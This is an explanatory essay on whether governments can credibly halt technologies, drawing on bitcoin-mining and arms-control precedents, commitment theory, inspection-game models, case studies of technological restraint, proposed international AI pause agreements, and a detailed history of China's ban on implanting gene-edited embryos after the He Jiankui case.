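# Can a state credibly halt a technology? What past bans and their reversals show

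## What a credible halt is

A halt is a state's attempt to stop or sharply slow a technology, temporarily or permanently. Governments have halted work on gene-edited babies, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, nuclear power, supersonic flight over land and whole classes of weapon. Some of these halts have held for decades. Others weakened as the work moved abroad or officials turned to other priorities, or ended when a new government took office. A halt is credible when firms, foreign governments and the state's own officials have reason to believe it will hold even once breaking it becomes attractive.

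In 2021 the Chinese government shut most of the country's bitcoin mines within weeks. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to bitcoin's ledger and earn new coins for doing so. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of the world's mining power fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September. The Centre doubted that anyone could rebuild on that scale in a month. More probably, many miners had never stopped and had routed their traffic through foreign servers to hide their location. Four years later, with the ban still in force, a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share at 14 percent, the third largest in the world.

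That episode raises three separate questions: can the state stop the activity, will it keep it stopped, and can others tell? Beijing clearly could close large mines fast. It did less well at keeping mining stopped, because cheap electricity drew miners back even though it never repealed the ban. An outsider who trusted the public figures in August 2021 would have judged the halt complete, and would probably have been wrong.

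A state may also be able and willing to stop but have no good way to prove it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. If the United States promised to build only harmless systems, rivals would have to believe that the systems they know about are harmless and that there are no hidden ones. Convincing them that there are no hidden systems might require something as invasive as tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

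### Pauses, bans and red lines

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt with an end date or a stated condition for ending it. A ban has neither, and stands until somebody repeals it. A red line is a state's promise never to permit one named act or capability, while allowing the rest of the technology to continue.

How much a state promises depends on the form of its halt. A government that restarts the day its pause expires has broken no promise, so a pause is easier to agree to but gives rivals little assurance about what the government will do afterward. A pause that lasts "until the technology is safe" commits a government even less if that government also decides what counts as safe.

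The economist Thomas Schelling thought that firm commitments usually have to be qualitative. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observed that a union can insist on a round $2.00 or on a principle such as profit sharing, but hardly on $2.07, because the next fraction along would do just as well. "No edited embryo enters a womb" is a qualitative red line that a government can hold. A training compute threshold, which caps the total computation that may go into one AI model, looks weaker because it is a number on a continuous scale. Schelling did allow that where performance is a matter of degree, the parties may have no choice except to pick an arbitrary limit.

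A halt can apply to research into whether a technology is possible, its development into a working product or procedure, its deployment, or its spread as others buy or copy it. China's mining ban applied to deployment. The machines, software and know-how survived, so miners could start again wherever they found power. An earlier halt removes more of the temptation, because a technology that hasn't been built can't be deployed. But early work is usually harder to see, and harder to separate from work the state wants to continue. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous AI capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a developer who had promised to leave one out would have to actively remove it, not just refrain from adding it.

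### Why a sincere promise may not last

Even when a state can stop a technology and sincerely intends to, there is reason to doubt that it will. The best-known account of why comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the best policy to announce can stop being the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency.

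One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everybody use it freely, but if a government were known to act on that reasoning, there would be few inventions.

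The two-period version of the argument is short. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what private people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, and S for the social good, which depends on all four. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

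A government that could bind itself beforehand would add to the left-hand side the effect of expected policy on earlier behaviour:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two choices are the same only when that extra term is zero. The later government has no reason to care about expectations that people have already acted on, even though nobody in the model is short-sighted or, in Kydland and Prescott's phrase, "stupid or evil".

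The laboratories, trained staff and suppliers of a halted industry are like the houses on the flood plain. A company that expects the government to relent will keep its people and equipment together, or move them abroad, and the more capacity it keeps, the easier it becomes for the government to relent. Kydland and Prescott suspected that expectations were having a similar effect on the oil industry of their day, with firms holding back from developing new sources because they expected price controls. They also noted that a change of administration shifts such expectations immediately, before the new officials have acted.

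Kydland and Prescott's remedy was rules simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, together with procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for instance, that Congress legislate fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. If the repeal of a halt took effect only after two years, rivals would have two years' notice. Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies, though, which would matter a great deal for a halt because a government would call a rival's breakthrough an emergency.

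### Ways of binding oneself

If a halt lacks credibility because the government will later be free to do what then looks best, the government can solve the problem by visibly giving up some of that freedom in advance. Schelling's essay is largely about such tactics. Much of it concerns threats and final offers, in which a negotiator wants to look immovable. A halt is closer to what Schelling called a promise, which the parties need whenever an agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat.

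Law is the most familiar device for making a halt credible. In Schelling's example, American negotiators hold a firmer position when Congress has fixed it by statute and clearly will not meet again in time to change it. A legislature in session can repeal a law if it changes its mind, so a law binds best where repeal is slow or needs the consent of many separate people, whom political scientists call veto players.

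Delegation gives the decision to someone with fixed instructions or different interests. An insurance company will take to court a claim that a private driver would settle, because the company's reputation affects later claims. An independent regulator could play the same role in a halt. The weakness, as Schelling saw, is that the other side can bargain with the third party for a release. A government that wants its halt lifted can likewise bargain with its own regulator, or replace the people who run it.

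A state can also destroy its capacity to resume the activity it has halted. Schelling wrote that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin the island. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees and think they would reassure a rival completely, if the rival could be sure of them. That condition is hard to meet for most technologies, because a state can destroy its plant and stockpiles, but the knowledge usually remains in people's heads and in published papers.

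Staking its reputation is an easier way for a state to make a halt credible. A leader who promises a halt in public stands to lose face abroad and votes at home by backing out. The domestic losses are called audience costs. According to Schelling, others must be able to see both the promise and the outcome, because they can't punish a breach they never hear of. Patell and Guest add that reputation matters only while a state still needs other states. A state that expected AI to leave the others unable to punish it might not care much what they thought.

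Outside inspection lets the parties see whether a halt is being kept. The other devices depend on this visibility, but unlike them, inspection does not itself take any option away. A firm similarly proves its costs by opening books that a reputable auditor has checked. The parties may have to inspect a proxy for what they care about. Employers pay salesmen on sales because they cannot observe effort, and inspectors of a halt will likewise count machines or read electricity meters because they cannot observe intentions.

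### When secret cheating does not pay

How good does inspection have to be? The mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus has a simple model that gives a number. In Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state that complies with an agreement gets zero. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains G. If inspectors catch it, it loses L. Write p for the chance that they catch it. Cheating then brings on average

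(1 − p)G − pL,

and this is zero or less when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

If G is 30 and L is 70, in whatever units the state uses to value them, the threshold is 30/100, or 0.30. At that detection chance, the expected gain from cheating (0.7 × 30 = 21) equals the expected loss (0.3 × 70 = 21). If the technology becomes more valuable during the halt and G rises to 60, the threshold rises to 60/130, or about 0.46. Inspectors who still catch three cheats in ten are as effective as before, but cheating now brings an average net gain of 21.

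Ticket inspection on the Munich transport system, another of Avenhaus's cases, follows the same formula. A passenger who dodges the fare saves the fare if no inspector comes, and loses the difference between the fine and the fare if one does, so the required frequency of checks is the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one trip in twenty is enough. Munich's real inspectors did not recover their costs, and Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual dodgers had learned to recognise them. The relevant p is the chance of inspection at the time and place the cheat picks, which may be well below the average.

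*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same trade-off to AI, modeling two rival powers that agree to pause. Each power gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side discovers the advance and both go back to racing. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, which puts the threshold at about 32 percent. The payoffs are illustrative, so this figure is not an estimate of the real threshold. In the model, deterrence can work even when inspectors would miss most violations, but a state that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would get away with it about 68 percent of the time.

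### What the test leaves out

L depends on what other states do after they detect a violation, not on the inspection system, and they may do very little. Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point at the start of the 1960s. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) separates measures that only restore the situation without a treaty from measures that also punish. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected restoration alone to deter poorly, because the cheat would either win or end up no worse off than before. In the test, L is then close to zero, so p has to be close to 1.

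That holds for a state that never valued the agreement much. In Gan's model, both sides dread the race so much that going back to it is punishment enough. But the finding has to come in time for the injured side to respond, and that side has to prefer responding to doing nothing. Gan assumes this preference by giving the injured side a payoff of 1.0 for resuming the race and 0.6 for sitting still. Real coalitions have been less dependable. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

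Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest state with probability a, and the state loses F when accused, honesty becomes less attractive and the threshold rises to (G + aF)/(G + L). With G = 30, L = 70, F = 20 and a = 0.1, it rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. False alarms have a more serious effect on the inspector, who now has a commitment problem too. An inspector who is confident that the state complies expects a check to produce nothing but an occasional false alarm, and would rather not check. A state that foresees this will cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the state complies again once the inspector announces a level of scrutiny in advance and the state believes it.

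Cheating also comes in degrees. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using limits inside AI chips to enforce agreements, models cheating as all or nothing but acknowledges that it can range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. It says a more detailed model is unlikely to overturn its main results. For such cases, Schelling advised attaching small penalties to small steps, since few people believe a threat of a huge penalty for a marginal offence.

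The largest omission is open withdrawal. The test describes a government with settled aims that wants to benefit from an agreement while breaking it. A government that has changed its mind can announce that it is leaving, which makes p equal to 1 without deterring it. Withdrawal may still have consequences. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with a real part in moving North Korea's leaders after they tried to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a government whose aims have changed will judge G and L differently. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials change, and so do the aims of those who remain. A promise that would be believable from a government with fixed aims can therefore fail, even if the people making it are sincere. Unlike inspection,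 a law with a waiting period slows their successors down, and destroyed capacity slows them further because they have to rebuild the plant and hire staff again.

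## What collections of past cases can and cannot show

Models can help predict when a halt should hold, but finding out whether halts have held in practice requires historical evidence. Several researchers concerned with advanced AI have looked for precedents, mostly to argue against the common belief that a technology with enough money or power behind it will get built whatever anyone decides.

The broadest list comes from Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, whose essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) draws on a longlist of about 160 candidate cases. The essay separates technologies that arrived late from those that people abandoned. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and states dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear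 weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas subjectively scored each candidate on how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to AI, and warned that many still needed proper investigation.

The research group AI Impacts studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms to other people. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger completed three studies, on geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. Some countries reject nuclear power, and others have made it prohibitively expensive. In 2023 the group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had fourteen other entries that nobody there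 had investigated, including airships and fracking.

Geoengineering here means putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Heninger (2023), in *Resisted Technological Temptation*, put its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried it. Heninger's explanation starts with climate scientists, who treated research on the subject as taboo until the influential Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than fifty by 2009. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, funding agencies followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Without experiments, governments had no evidence that deployment would be safe.

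In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. After a series of medical scandals, the US Congress created institutional review boards in 1974 to judge whether research is ethical. Boards tend to be cautious because they are blamed for approving harmful trials but get little credit for approving useful ones. Heninger acknowledges in a companion study of challenge trials (2023), however, that the boards only slowed these trials and approved dozens of them.

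A set of six short case studies also gives numerical estimates of what protest achieved, covering geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-destroying chemicals and genetically modified crops. Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. For the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment planned for Swedish skies, the estimate is 30 to 60 percentage points. It is 30 to 50 points for Europe's de facto moratorium on modified crops in the late 1990s, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme. These are one person's judgements after two to four hours of research per case, and that person had taken part in AI protests. The SCoPEx estimate relies heavily on the fact that the experiment's advisory committee suspended the test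 about a month after Saami and environmental groups demanded its cancellation.

All this work supports the claim that no technology is inevitable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most of us suppose. In one of Grace's examples, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, identifies causes of restraint from Heninger's studies: social norms backed by enforceable rules, the influence of scientists while a field is young, memorable disasters, and regulators who gain nothing by granting approval. Maas's causes include less principled ones, such as bureaucratic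 infighting, cost and political instability.

### From a list of halts to the odds of one

One good case would establish the claim that "no technology is inevitable." But a government planning a halt needs to know how often halts hold and what makes them hold, and it can't learn either from a list of successes. Suppose leading scientists had opposed 80 of 100 halted technologies. If they had also opposed 20 that went ahead, then 80 of the 100 technologies they opposed were halted. If they had opposed 320 that went ahead, then only 80 of 400, or one in five, were halted. The list of 100 halts would look the same either way.

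Collections that select cases by opposition, whether or not it succeeded, make halting a technology look harder. Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, traced resistance to new technologies over six centuries. The examples in The Conversation's interview with Juma include refrigeration, margarine and recorded music, which all spread despite opposition. This selection is also biased, because a technology that opponents stopped early may never have become well known enough for a historian to include.

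Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) has the most useful design because it compares failed attempts at arms control with successful ones. They conclude that a weapon's military value matters most to whether arms control succeeds, and that many of the successes concern weapons that were not especially effective. Chemical weapons are a partial exception, since even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks. The form of the rule matters too. Flat prohibitions, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, have mostly done better than rules allowing a weapon against some targets and not others. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing were conditional in this way, and they collapsed in wartime. These comparisons would have been impossible with the successes alone, but they still depend on attempts that left a record, so they miss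 proposals that officials dismissed before anyone drafted a rule.

Maas thinks the bias runs mostly the other way. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, whereas a machine that was never built gets little attention, and later observers assume it would never have worked. This is a fair reason to think restraint is more common than it looks, but it doesn't show how many of the forgotten projects were abandoned because somebody feared the consequences. Maas accepts that in some cases the people who gave up a technology simply thought it was unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

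Even in the best-researched cases, it is hard to tell how much a country gave up by holding back. Geoengineering might bring the world trillions, but Heninger estimates that a large country acting for itself would see a net gain on the order of $10 billion a year. An individual government therefore stood to gain somewhere between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. A single coastal city would do as well or better by building levees. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is the uncertainty over who could capture the gains.

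The challenge-trial figures are even less reliable. Heninger estimates that faster trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. This assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but Heninger also says that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when Pfizer published the results of its conventional trial. Exposing volunteers directly to sick patients would have avoided the preparations, but Heninger calls the estimate for that approach very speculative. Ethical caution may therefore have cost much less in that pandemic than Heninger's main estimate.

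Small exceptions to a halt are easy to miss. In March 2023 Heninger wrote that nobody was doing outdoor stratospheric experiments and that both attempts since 2010 had failed. Yet in 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets had released particles from balloons in Mexico, and an independent researcher had flown small balloons in Britain. The quantities were trivial and the flights produced little science, but they show that opposition strong enough to stop Harvard did not stop everyone. Mexico's government moved to ban such experiments only after the start-up's flights.

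The result also depends on what is counted. Most states that considered building nuclear weapons gave up, so a count of national programmes shows restraint, while a count of technologies shows a failure of restraint because the weapons exist. Early researchers may have neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for decades because money and hardware favoured other methods. Maas correctly classes this as a delay, but nobody had promised to avoid neural networks, and nothing stopped researchers from taking them up later. Many of the longlist's entries do not involve a state setting out to stop a technology.

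### Why early electric cars drop out

Maas lists the electric car among his cases of delay. According to Maas, electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. If that is right, culture held back a promising technology for most of a century.

Weak batteries are the obvious rival explanation. Early electric cars suited short journeys, and the energy density of batteries has risen several-fold since 1990 alone. The two explanations also overlap, because a wish to go touring is a wish for range, which the electric car lacked. Culture may still have mattered somewhat. Drivers had to crank early petrol cars by hand, which helped give the electric car its reputation as a woman's vehicle. More demand for electric cars might also have drawn more money into batteries. But counting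 the case as cultural restraint would require evidence that buyers rejected electric cars that could have served them as well as petrol cars.

Even if such evidence turned up, the case would still fail AI Impacts' test, because carmakers weren't giving up a profit to spare other people harm. Concern for others would, if anything, have favoured the electric car, which polluted the streets far less. The case also wouldn't count as a halt, since no government had banned electric cars or promised to. Electric cars lost in the market and came back when their main component improved, so a government can't use the case to judge whether its own ban would last.

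### Does AI belong in this company?

Maas is cautious about applying this record to AI. Restraint by a single country seems to have been easier when a project would take a long time, might not succeed and offered nothing to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas found these features absent or weaker in AI. Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute investment in AI by the United States and China to its potential to amplify a state's power.

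Grace replies that demand for a technology depends on what people believe they would get from it. If a kind of AI would probably ruin whoever built it, building it has no value to them, and they have no underlying economic incentive to do so. As Grace recognises, this argument works only if the builders believe the AI would probably ruin them. Even then, they might take the gamble if they expect the harm to come late enough.

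The more general a technology is, the harder it is to say what a halt would forbid. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think a pledge of "no AI" would be about as workable as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". But states did ban one narrow application of chemistry, exploding bullets, without banning chemistry itself. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect limits on particular military uses of AI to be more feasible than a general ban.

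Those who think a broader halt is possible point to AI's inputs. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases much of its case for monitoring on the complex, centralised manufacture of those chips. This is compatible with Scharre and Lamberth's point that AI is widely available, because AI can be widely used even while frontier training is concentrated. That concentration may not last. The same proposal warns that better algorithms could sharply reduce the computation needed for a given capability, and it would restrict some research for that reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that inspectors would also have to watch small clusters of chips if those clusters could run catastrophically dangerous models.

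Chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works report considerable differences between the two: private companies lead AI development, software is hard to inspect, and no event has produced agreement about AI's danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Chips give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden store. A trained model can also leak as a file, which has no direct nuclear counterpart.

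Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, warnings about approaches that failed, and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. AI doesn't have to be much like a nuclear weapon for any of these uses. But they don't yield probabilities, and some of the reviewed works acknowledge that nuclear history is a single case. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review is a poor guide to how many scholars find the analogy useless.

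Korzekwa argues that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so preventing most of them removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a halt as successful as the one on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

### What to record about each case

Because the cases differ so much, it helps to compare them on the same five factors. Strength of demand is what the technology is worth to whoever would decide to build or use it, which may be far less than its worth to the world. In the inspection model, this is the gain from cheating. Visibility is how easily officials or rivals can notice the activity, and it determines the chance of catching a cheat. The number of actors includes everyone able to carry on the work, even small firms and lone researchers, whether or not they signed an agreement. A substitute lets people reach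 the same end another way, which makes a halt easier to maintain. Ease of movement is how easily the work can shift to another country, funder or legal form, a process called displacement.

| Feature | Stratospheric geoengineering | COVID-19 challenge trials |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of demand | About $10 billion a year, net, for a large country | Perhaps billions in extra profit for a leading vaccine maker |
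| Visibility | High for a planet-wide programme, low for a few balloons | High, because a lawful trial needs a review board's approval |
| Number of actors | Few able to cool the planet, many able to release a little material | A few leading vaccine developers, many review boards |
| Substitutes | Cutting emissions, at greater cost; levees for a single city | Conventional trials, which took about four months |
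| Ease of movement | Easy for small releases | Moderate: British researchers went ahead after most others lost interest |

A halt can change the features that seem to explain it, so it matters when those features were measured. Korzekwa notes that when regulation and opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. Someone who measured demand decades later would find an expensive technology that few utilities wanted, and might conclude that stopping it had been easy. A collection should therefore record demand when the halt began, and again whenever the technology or its rivals changed.

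## China's ban on gene-edited babies

Germline editing alters DNA in sperm, eggs or early embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo may carry the change in every cell and pass it on to descendants. Editing a patient's blood or muscle cells, known as somatic editing, normally affects only that patient. Both became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a sequence the user chooses. Germline editing might one day let parents avoid passing on a serious disease. But CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place or changes only some of an embryo's cells, and later generations could inherit the errors.

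China lets scientists edit human embryos in the laboratory but forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Schelling thought qualitative limits like this were the easiest to hold. China had adopted the ban by 2003, but a scientist in Shenzhen violated it in 2018.

### A prohibition with almost no penalty

*On Gene Edited Babies* (Library of Congress, 2018), published shortly after the scandal broke, describes the rules in force at the time. Guidelines that two Chinese ministries issued in 2003 allowed research on genetically modified embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and prohibited implanting them in a person or an animal. Separate measures from 2001 restricted assisted reproduction to approved hospitals, and the accompanying technical standards prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction.

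The 2003 guidelines contained no penalties. A hospital that broke the 2001 measures could be fined up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and the staff responsible could face administrative punishment. The national legislature had passed no law on embryo editing, and the Criminal Law did not mention it. The ethics committee of the researcher's own institution was mainly responsible for spotting forbidden projects.

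Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* (2021) gives two reasons why the guidelines failed. Local authorities don't always apply ministry guidelines evenly, especially in regions that Beijing has given more freedom to pursue economic growth. The guidelines also predated CRISPR gene editing by a decade, so researchers may not have given them much weight.

### The experiment and the trial

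He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. His team tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the official account of the verdict, the team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. The medical case for the edit was poor, because clinics can already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation.

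On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui told the Associated Press that gene-edited twin girls had been born. More than 300 scientists signed a statement denouncing the work, and the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, where he presented it days later, called it medically unnecessary. The science ministry imposed sanctions on 29 November, and his university fired him in January 2019. According to Xinhua, news of the births prompted the official investigation. The Chinese state had not detected the experiment before He announced it.

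In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, 100 times the maximum fine for a hospital under the 2001 measures. Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou received 18 months with a two-year reprieve. All three pleaded guilty. The court closed the trial to the public, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* (2019), so outsiders know the evidence mainly from the official summary.

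The charge fitted the case badly because legislators had written it for people who treat patients without a medical licence. The prosecutors relied on the fact that none of the three was a qualified doctor, so a licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing might have had a defence. Sixth Tone reports that many lawyers also doubted whether editing an embryo was a "medical service", and whether largely theoretical risks could count as "serious consequences". The prosecution showed that Beijing was willing to punish a breach even when its law barely covered it. That may have frightened other researchers, but they couldn't tell from the verdict exactly which acts were criminal.

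### What each later rule added

The Civil Code, which the legislature adopted in May 2020, requires medical and scientific research on human genes and embryos to follow the relevant laws and not to endanger health, violate ethical norms or harm the public interest, China Daily reported. This obligation had previously rested on ministry documents, which rank below statute. The code sets no prison term or fine for breaching it, but places the clause among the personal rights that people can defend in a civil court.

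The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, added an offence the law had lacked. Since 1 March 2021, Article 336-1 has criminalised "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies", in Sixth Tone's translation. It also criminalises implanting an edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. "Serious" cases carry a fine and either up to three years in prison or a short detention. "Especially serious" cases carry a fine and three to seven years in prison.

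The amendment mostly made a conviction more certain, because the new article applies to both doctors and laypeople and so closes the gap in the old charge of illegal medical practice. The penalty is no harsher than under the old charge, which can bring up to ten years in prison if a patient's health is seriously damaged, and more if the patient dies.

Legislators also removed a possible loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *China to criminalize human genetic resources violations*, the 2020 draft punished implantation "in violation of relevant State regulations". That wording would have let a ministry legalise implantation by changing its own rules. The final text drops the phrase, so legalisation would normally require the legislature to amend the code. The word "serious" still gives courts some discretion, because they might decide that an officially approved trial did not qualify.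 Ye (2022), in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos*, observed that the legislature had explained the offence only briefly and that no other country had ever had a case to learn from.

In February 2023 the government issued new rules for the ethics committees that are supposed to stop such projects early. The 2016 rules had covered medical institutions, and the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) extends the duty of ethical review to universities, such as the one that employed He Jiankui, and research institutes. Each institution must register its committee within three months of forming it and report on its work every year. Reviewers must pay special attention to research involving embryos. Registration should make it easier to check whether an ethics certificate comes from a real committee.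 But each committee still answers to the institution that appoints its members, which may want the project to go ahead.

China then added a guideline on human genome editing, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* (2024), written by a subcommittee of the national ethics committee. It forbids using edited germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos for pregnancy. *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing* (Wang, 2024) translates it as calling any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted" at present. Such research could be considered once scientists have solved the safety and effectiveness problems, society has reached a broad consensus, and strict assessment and supervision are in place. Like the 2003 guidelines, it has no penalties.

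The Criminal Law states a ban, but the guideline reads like a pause, and Chinese officials would themselves decide whether the conditions for ending the pause had been met. *China's ethics guidelines* (Zhang, 2024) counts the guideline as at least the fourth national restatement of the ban in recent years and interprets it as a sign that the government was preparing to support more genome-editing research. In 2023, the national ethics committee lost its administrative function and became a body of academic experts that could describe the ban but had little power to enforce it.

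Order 818, issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, introduced the enforcement powers. The order, titled *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research* (2025), has been in force since 1 May 2026. It covers new biomedical technologies in general and never mentions gene editing by name, but it applies to germline editing through two provisions. Article 8 counts manipulating sperm, eggs or embryos as clinical research if the result is then implanted in a person to develop. Article 9 bars everyone from clinical research on technologies that the state has expressly prohibited "or that involve significant ethical issues".

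An institution that breaks this rule faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or ten to twenty times its illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan. It also loses the right to do such research for five years and may lose its licence. The people responsible face fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and a research ban of ten years to life, and any medical staff among them lose their certificates. Criminal prosecution is also possible.

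The most useful additions may be those that help officials detect breaches. Earlier rules had mostly increased the penalties for those caught. Health departments can enter research sites, copy records and seize equipment. They must pay rewards for tips that prove true and keep informants' names confidential. A law professor whom Wang interviewed in 2024 had asked for such a whistleblowing mechanism. An embryo experiment needs embryologists, nurses and patients, so several people could report it.

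The order took a long time to arrive, and it is less strict than the first draft on one point. *China Proposes New Gene-Editing Regulations* (Akst, 2019) describes the draft that the health commission published in February 2019, three months after the scandal. It would have required researchers to get government approval before starting a trial of an experimental technology such as gene editing. Under the final order, a hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve the trial, and the hospital files the papers with the national health department within five working days. The department then has specialists evaluate the trial and must stop it if they find major risks. Germline trials are illegal either way, but regulators are less likely to notice a mislabelled one if they rely on hospitals to file honestly.

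### What laboratories may still do

The criminal penalties apply only to implantation. Scientists in China may still edit embryos in a dish if they obtain them legally, show why no alternative would work, pass ethical review, dispose of the remains properly and keep to the 14-day limit on growing embryos.

This makes the ban easy to understand, but it applies only at the last step, transferring an embryo to a womb. Researchers can lawfully improve every earlier step, and the transfer is routine in any fertility clinic, so a team that had perfected its methods in the laboratory could break the ban in an afternoon. Australia's ban applies earlier. Under the provision published by AustLII, an Australian legal database, anyone who alters the genome of a human cell and intends the change to be heritable commits an offence that carries 15 years in prison, even if no embryo reaches a womb.

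He Jiankui's career after prison shows how much related research China's ban still permits. He was released in April 2022 and by the end of that year had opened a Beijing laboratory to work on gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos, first in mice and then in human eggs unfit for pregnancy, to test a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. A private university in Wuhan hired him the same year. He kept his skills through his punishment, and none of this work breaks Article 336-1 as long as nobody implants an embryo.

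### Why no further births have come to light

Nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child, in China or elsewhere, since the three in He Jiankui's experiment, though a few people have shown interest. Soon after the 2018 announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked him for training in embryo editing. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, at first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed.

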